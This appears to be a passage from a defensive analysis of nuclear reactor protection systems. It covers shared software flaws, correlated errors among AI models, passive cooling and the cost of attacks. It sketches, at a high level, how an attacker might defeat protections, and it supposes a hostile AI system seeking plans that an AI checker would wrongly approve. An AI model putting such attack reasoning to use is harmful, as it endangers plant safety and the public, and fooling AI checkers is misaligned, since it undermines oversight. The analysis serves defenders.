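For pressurised water reactors, the rule requires diversity only "from sensor output" onwards, so both systems may rely on the same sensors. That is reasonable for accidents if there are several reliable sensors. But an attacker who could falsify the shared readings, as Stuxnet did at Natanz, would not need to defeat either system.

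### Shared flaws in digital protection

Digital protection systems make shared flaws more likely, because the redundant channels often run the same software. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, published in June 2026, summarises an earlier review of incident reports from US nuclear plants. The reviewers found 97 failures involving digital systems between 2005 and early 2016, and classed 18 of them as potential or confirmed common-cause failures.

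The NRC's policy on common-cause failures dates from 1993. In Dorman (2022), *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, the agency's senior manager asked the commissioners to let applicants use risk estimates, even to justify omitting diverse automatic equipment. The commissioners agreed, with edits, in May 2023.

*Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023) sets out a policy that requires applicants to look for shared flaws and show that each resulting failure can be "reasonably prevented or mitigated or is not risk significant". If they cannot, the plant needs a diverse means of performing the affected function, which may be a manual control if people can act in time. The control room must normally also have independent displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions, but these do not have to be hardwired (connected by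 dedicated wires with no software in between).

The risk estimates make sense for accidents, since money spent guarding against a very unlikely failure could instead prevent likelier ones. But they don't apply to a flaw that an attacker can trigger at will. If a plant used such an estimate to justify leaving out a diverse system, the attacker would have one less system to defeat.

The policy was written to address design defects rather than attacks. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which tells staff how to review applications, uses "common-cause failure" only for failures caused by a hidden design defect. It has staff review cybersecurity features only to check that they do not make the safety system less reliable. It does say that safety systems should have no electronic path for unauthorised access, and it accepts a one-way hardware link as a way to achieve this. In June 2026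 the NRC (2026) proposed replacing many of the detailed requirements in its separate security rules with performance-based ones.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

If a program might contain a hidden flaw, an obvious remedy is to have several teams write it separately and choose the output by vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

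Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After every program had passed 200 test cases, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, while the statistics imply that this would have happened in only about 126 if the programs had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

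The faults analysed by then included some shared by programs from both universities, so coordination did not explain them. People working separately had misunderstood the same difficult geometry. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers.

Voting still greatly reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that a single program failed in about 700 cases per million on average, while a voting group of three failed in about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the groups of three would have failed in only about one case per million.

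The reply was part of a bitter dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and his former students argued that the experiment had used casual classroom programming and too little testing. They pointed to a UCLA study of six programs in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had not tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults differ. They added that a NASA-led group, which included one of their critics, had reached the same conclusion as they had, using programs developed much as UCLA's had been. This is their own account, but the NASA result strongly supports their conclusion. The critics may still be right that better methods reduce shared faults, though they had not shown it by experiment.

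Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at very high levels of reliability. For example, aviation regulators want some failures to occur less than once in a billion hours, and running one copy of a program for that long would take about 114,000 years.

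### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Writing several versions of a program used to be expensive, but AI has made it cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, using models from several companies and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 initial tests, and 27 of those programs made no errors in a million cases.

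The other programs tended to fail together. Two or more failed in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Programs written by different companies' agents, in all three languages, made this mistake.

Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and voting again reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About 68 percent of the groups never failed, but the rest failed about 416 times each, close to the maximum of 419. Voting had removed the individual mistakes but not the shared one, so an attacker who knew about the shared mistake could defeat almost a third of the groups by choosing an input that triggered it.

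*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs gave 43 percent of the improvement it would have given if the programs failed independently, and only 27 percent when the same model wrote all three. Asking the models for unconventional solutions made little difference. Failures overlapped most on unusual inputs, such as the largest values the program had to accept, which an attacker would be likely to try.

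These results also matter for operators who would use one AI system to check another's work, such as a restart plan. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Weak models alone cannot explain the vote's lower accuracy, because 15 independent models that were each right only 75 percent of the time would reach about 98 percent by majority vote.

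Choosing models from different companies may help less than it appears to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two.

That study also found that more accurate models agree more in their errors, but Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models fail in more distinctive ways. The first study used mostly multiple-choice questions and the second used code, and both tested models weaker than today's best. It is therefore unclear whether shared errors are becoming more or less common as AI improves. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were sometimes confident in the same wrong answer, but it had only 12 such answers.

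All of these were honest mistakes. A hostile AI system could look for plans that its checker would wrongly approve, so the checker would probably miss them more often than it misses ordinary errors. An AI checker may still be worth having, but a power-flow calculation or a person with an independent measurement would be a more diverse check.

### Cooling the core after shutdown

Stopping the chain reaction doesn't stop the heat. The fragments of split atoms are radioactive and keep releasing energy as they decay. A standard approximation for this decay heat, as a share of the reactor's full power $P_0$, is

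$$\frac{P(t)}{P_0} \approx 0.066\left[t^{-0.2} - (t+T)^{-0.2}\right],$$

where $t$ is the time since shutdown and $T$ the time the reactor had been running, both in seconds. A reactor that had produced 3,000 megawatts of heat for a year would still produce about 32 megawatts an hour after shutdown, 14 after a day, 10 after three days and 4 after a month. At 14 megawatts, it could boil away about 22 tonnes of water an hour.

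The NRC therefore lists core heat removal as a safety function separate from control of the chain reaction. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, all three operating reactors shut down after an earthquake. A tsunami then knocked out most of the power for cooling, and all three cores melted within days. An attacker could aim for a similar result by attacking the power supply and pumps instead of the trip system.

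Most reactors now in use need pumps to remove decay heat over the long term. Many have one pump that runs on steam from the reactor's own heat, but its controls and instruments usually depend on batteries that run out within hours. After that, staff need generators or portable pumps, or must run the steam-driven pump by hand with few working instruments.

Passive cooling relies on gravity, evaporation and the natural rise of warm water and air. In Westinghouse's AP1000, valves open when they lose power, and water circulates without pumps between the core and a large tank. The water in the tank eventually boils, and the steam condenses on the inside of the steel containment vessel. Water from a tank on the roof runs down the outside of the vessel and carries the heat away.

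Westinghouse designed this cooling system to work for 72 hours without operators or outside power, after which somebody has to refill the roof tank. Some smaller reactors are designed to go longer without intervention. NuScale expects its reactors to need none, because they sit in a pool with enough water to cool them until air can remove the remaining decay heat.

Valves that open when they lose power give cooling the same advantage as falling control rods. To stop the cooling, an attacker would have to hold the valves shut, drain a tank beforehand without anyone noticing, or stop people from refilling it three days later. Three days is much longer than the 16 hours Spain needed to restore its grid in 2025, though a grid restart under attack might take more than three days. Even then, a crew with a portable pump and a water supply could refill the tank without the grid. At the few plants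 with passive cooling, people can therefore do by hand a job that would otherwise depend on machines.

### What diversity costs an attacker

Engineers chose most of these protections to deal with accidents, and an attacker would have a way around many of them.

| Protection | Accident it deals with | What an attacker might do |
|---|---|---|
| Rods that fall when power stops | Loss of power or signal | Make the protection software keep the power on |
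| Two coils in each trip breaker | A worn part | Take over the system that controls both |
| Diverse equipment under the 1984 rule | A fault in the trip system | Falsify readings from shared sensors |
| Separately written programs | One programmer's mistake | Find a mistake they share, or a different one in each |
| Manual controls | Failure of the automatic system | Show normal readings so that nobody uses them |
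| Passive cooling | Loss of pumps and power | Tamper with tanks or valves beforehand |

An attacker needs $n$ flaws to defeat $n$ diverse protections that have none in common. Suppose that each attempt to find a usable flaw in one protection succeeds with probability $q$, and that the attacker can afford $m$ attempts on each. If all the attempts are independent, the chance of finding a flaw in every protection is

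$$\left[1-(1-q)^m\right]^n.$$

If $q$ is 5 percent, an invented figure, a human team that can make 10 attempts on each design has a 40 percent chance against one design but only about 6 percent against all three. For an attacker that can make 100 attempts on each, the chances are 99 and 98 percent, so diversity makes little difference.

Cheap AI labour could turn the first attacker into the second. If a human attempt takes a week, 300 attempts would take one person almost six years. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on a simulated corporate network used an estimated $50 of computing, and 300 attempts at that price would cost $15,000. Finding a flaw in a reactor's protection system is a different task and may cost far more, but the cost would have to be enormously higher to deter a government or a well-funded AI system.

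This calculation probably exaggerates the loss. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so 100 attempts by the same AI system achieve less than 100 independent ones. As in Kyiv, the attacker also needs the right equipment to test each attack. Each additional design also requires another intrusion into a live plant. If each intrusion has a 20 percent chance of raising an alarm, three have a 49 percent chance of raising at least one. Diversity therefore still gives defenders more opportunities to notice an attack, even if it no longer makes the flaws hard to find.

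Using AI to write the diverse programs could weaken them further, because one shared mistake might again be enough to defeat them all. AI also makes it easier for defenders to search for shared mistakes before installing anything, but an attacker needs only one serious mistake that they missed.

Equipment without software changes the result much more. For a purely remote attack on a hardwired switch that cuts power to the rods, $q$ is zero however many times the attacker tries. The attacker has to reach the switch through a person or persuade the operators that they don't need it. If a plant can afford one more protection, a hardwired or mechanical one is therefore usually a better choice than a third computer from a third supplier.
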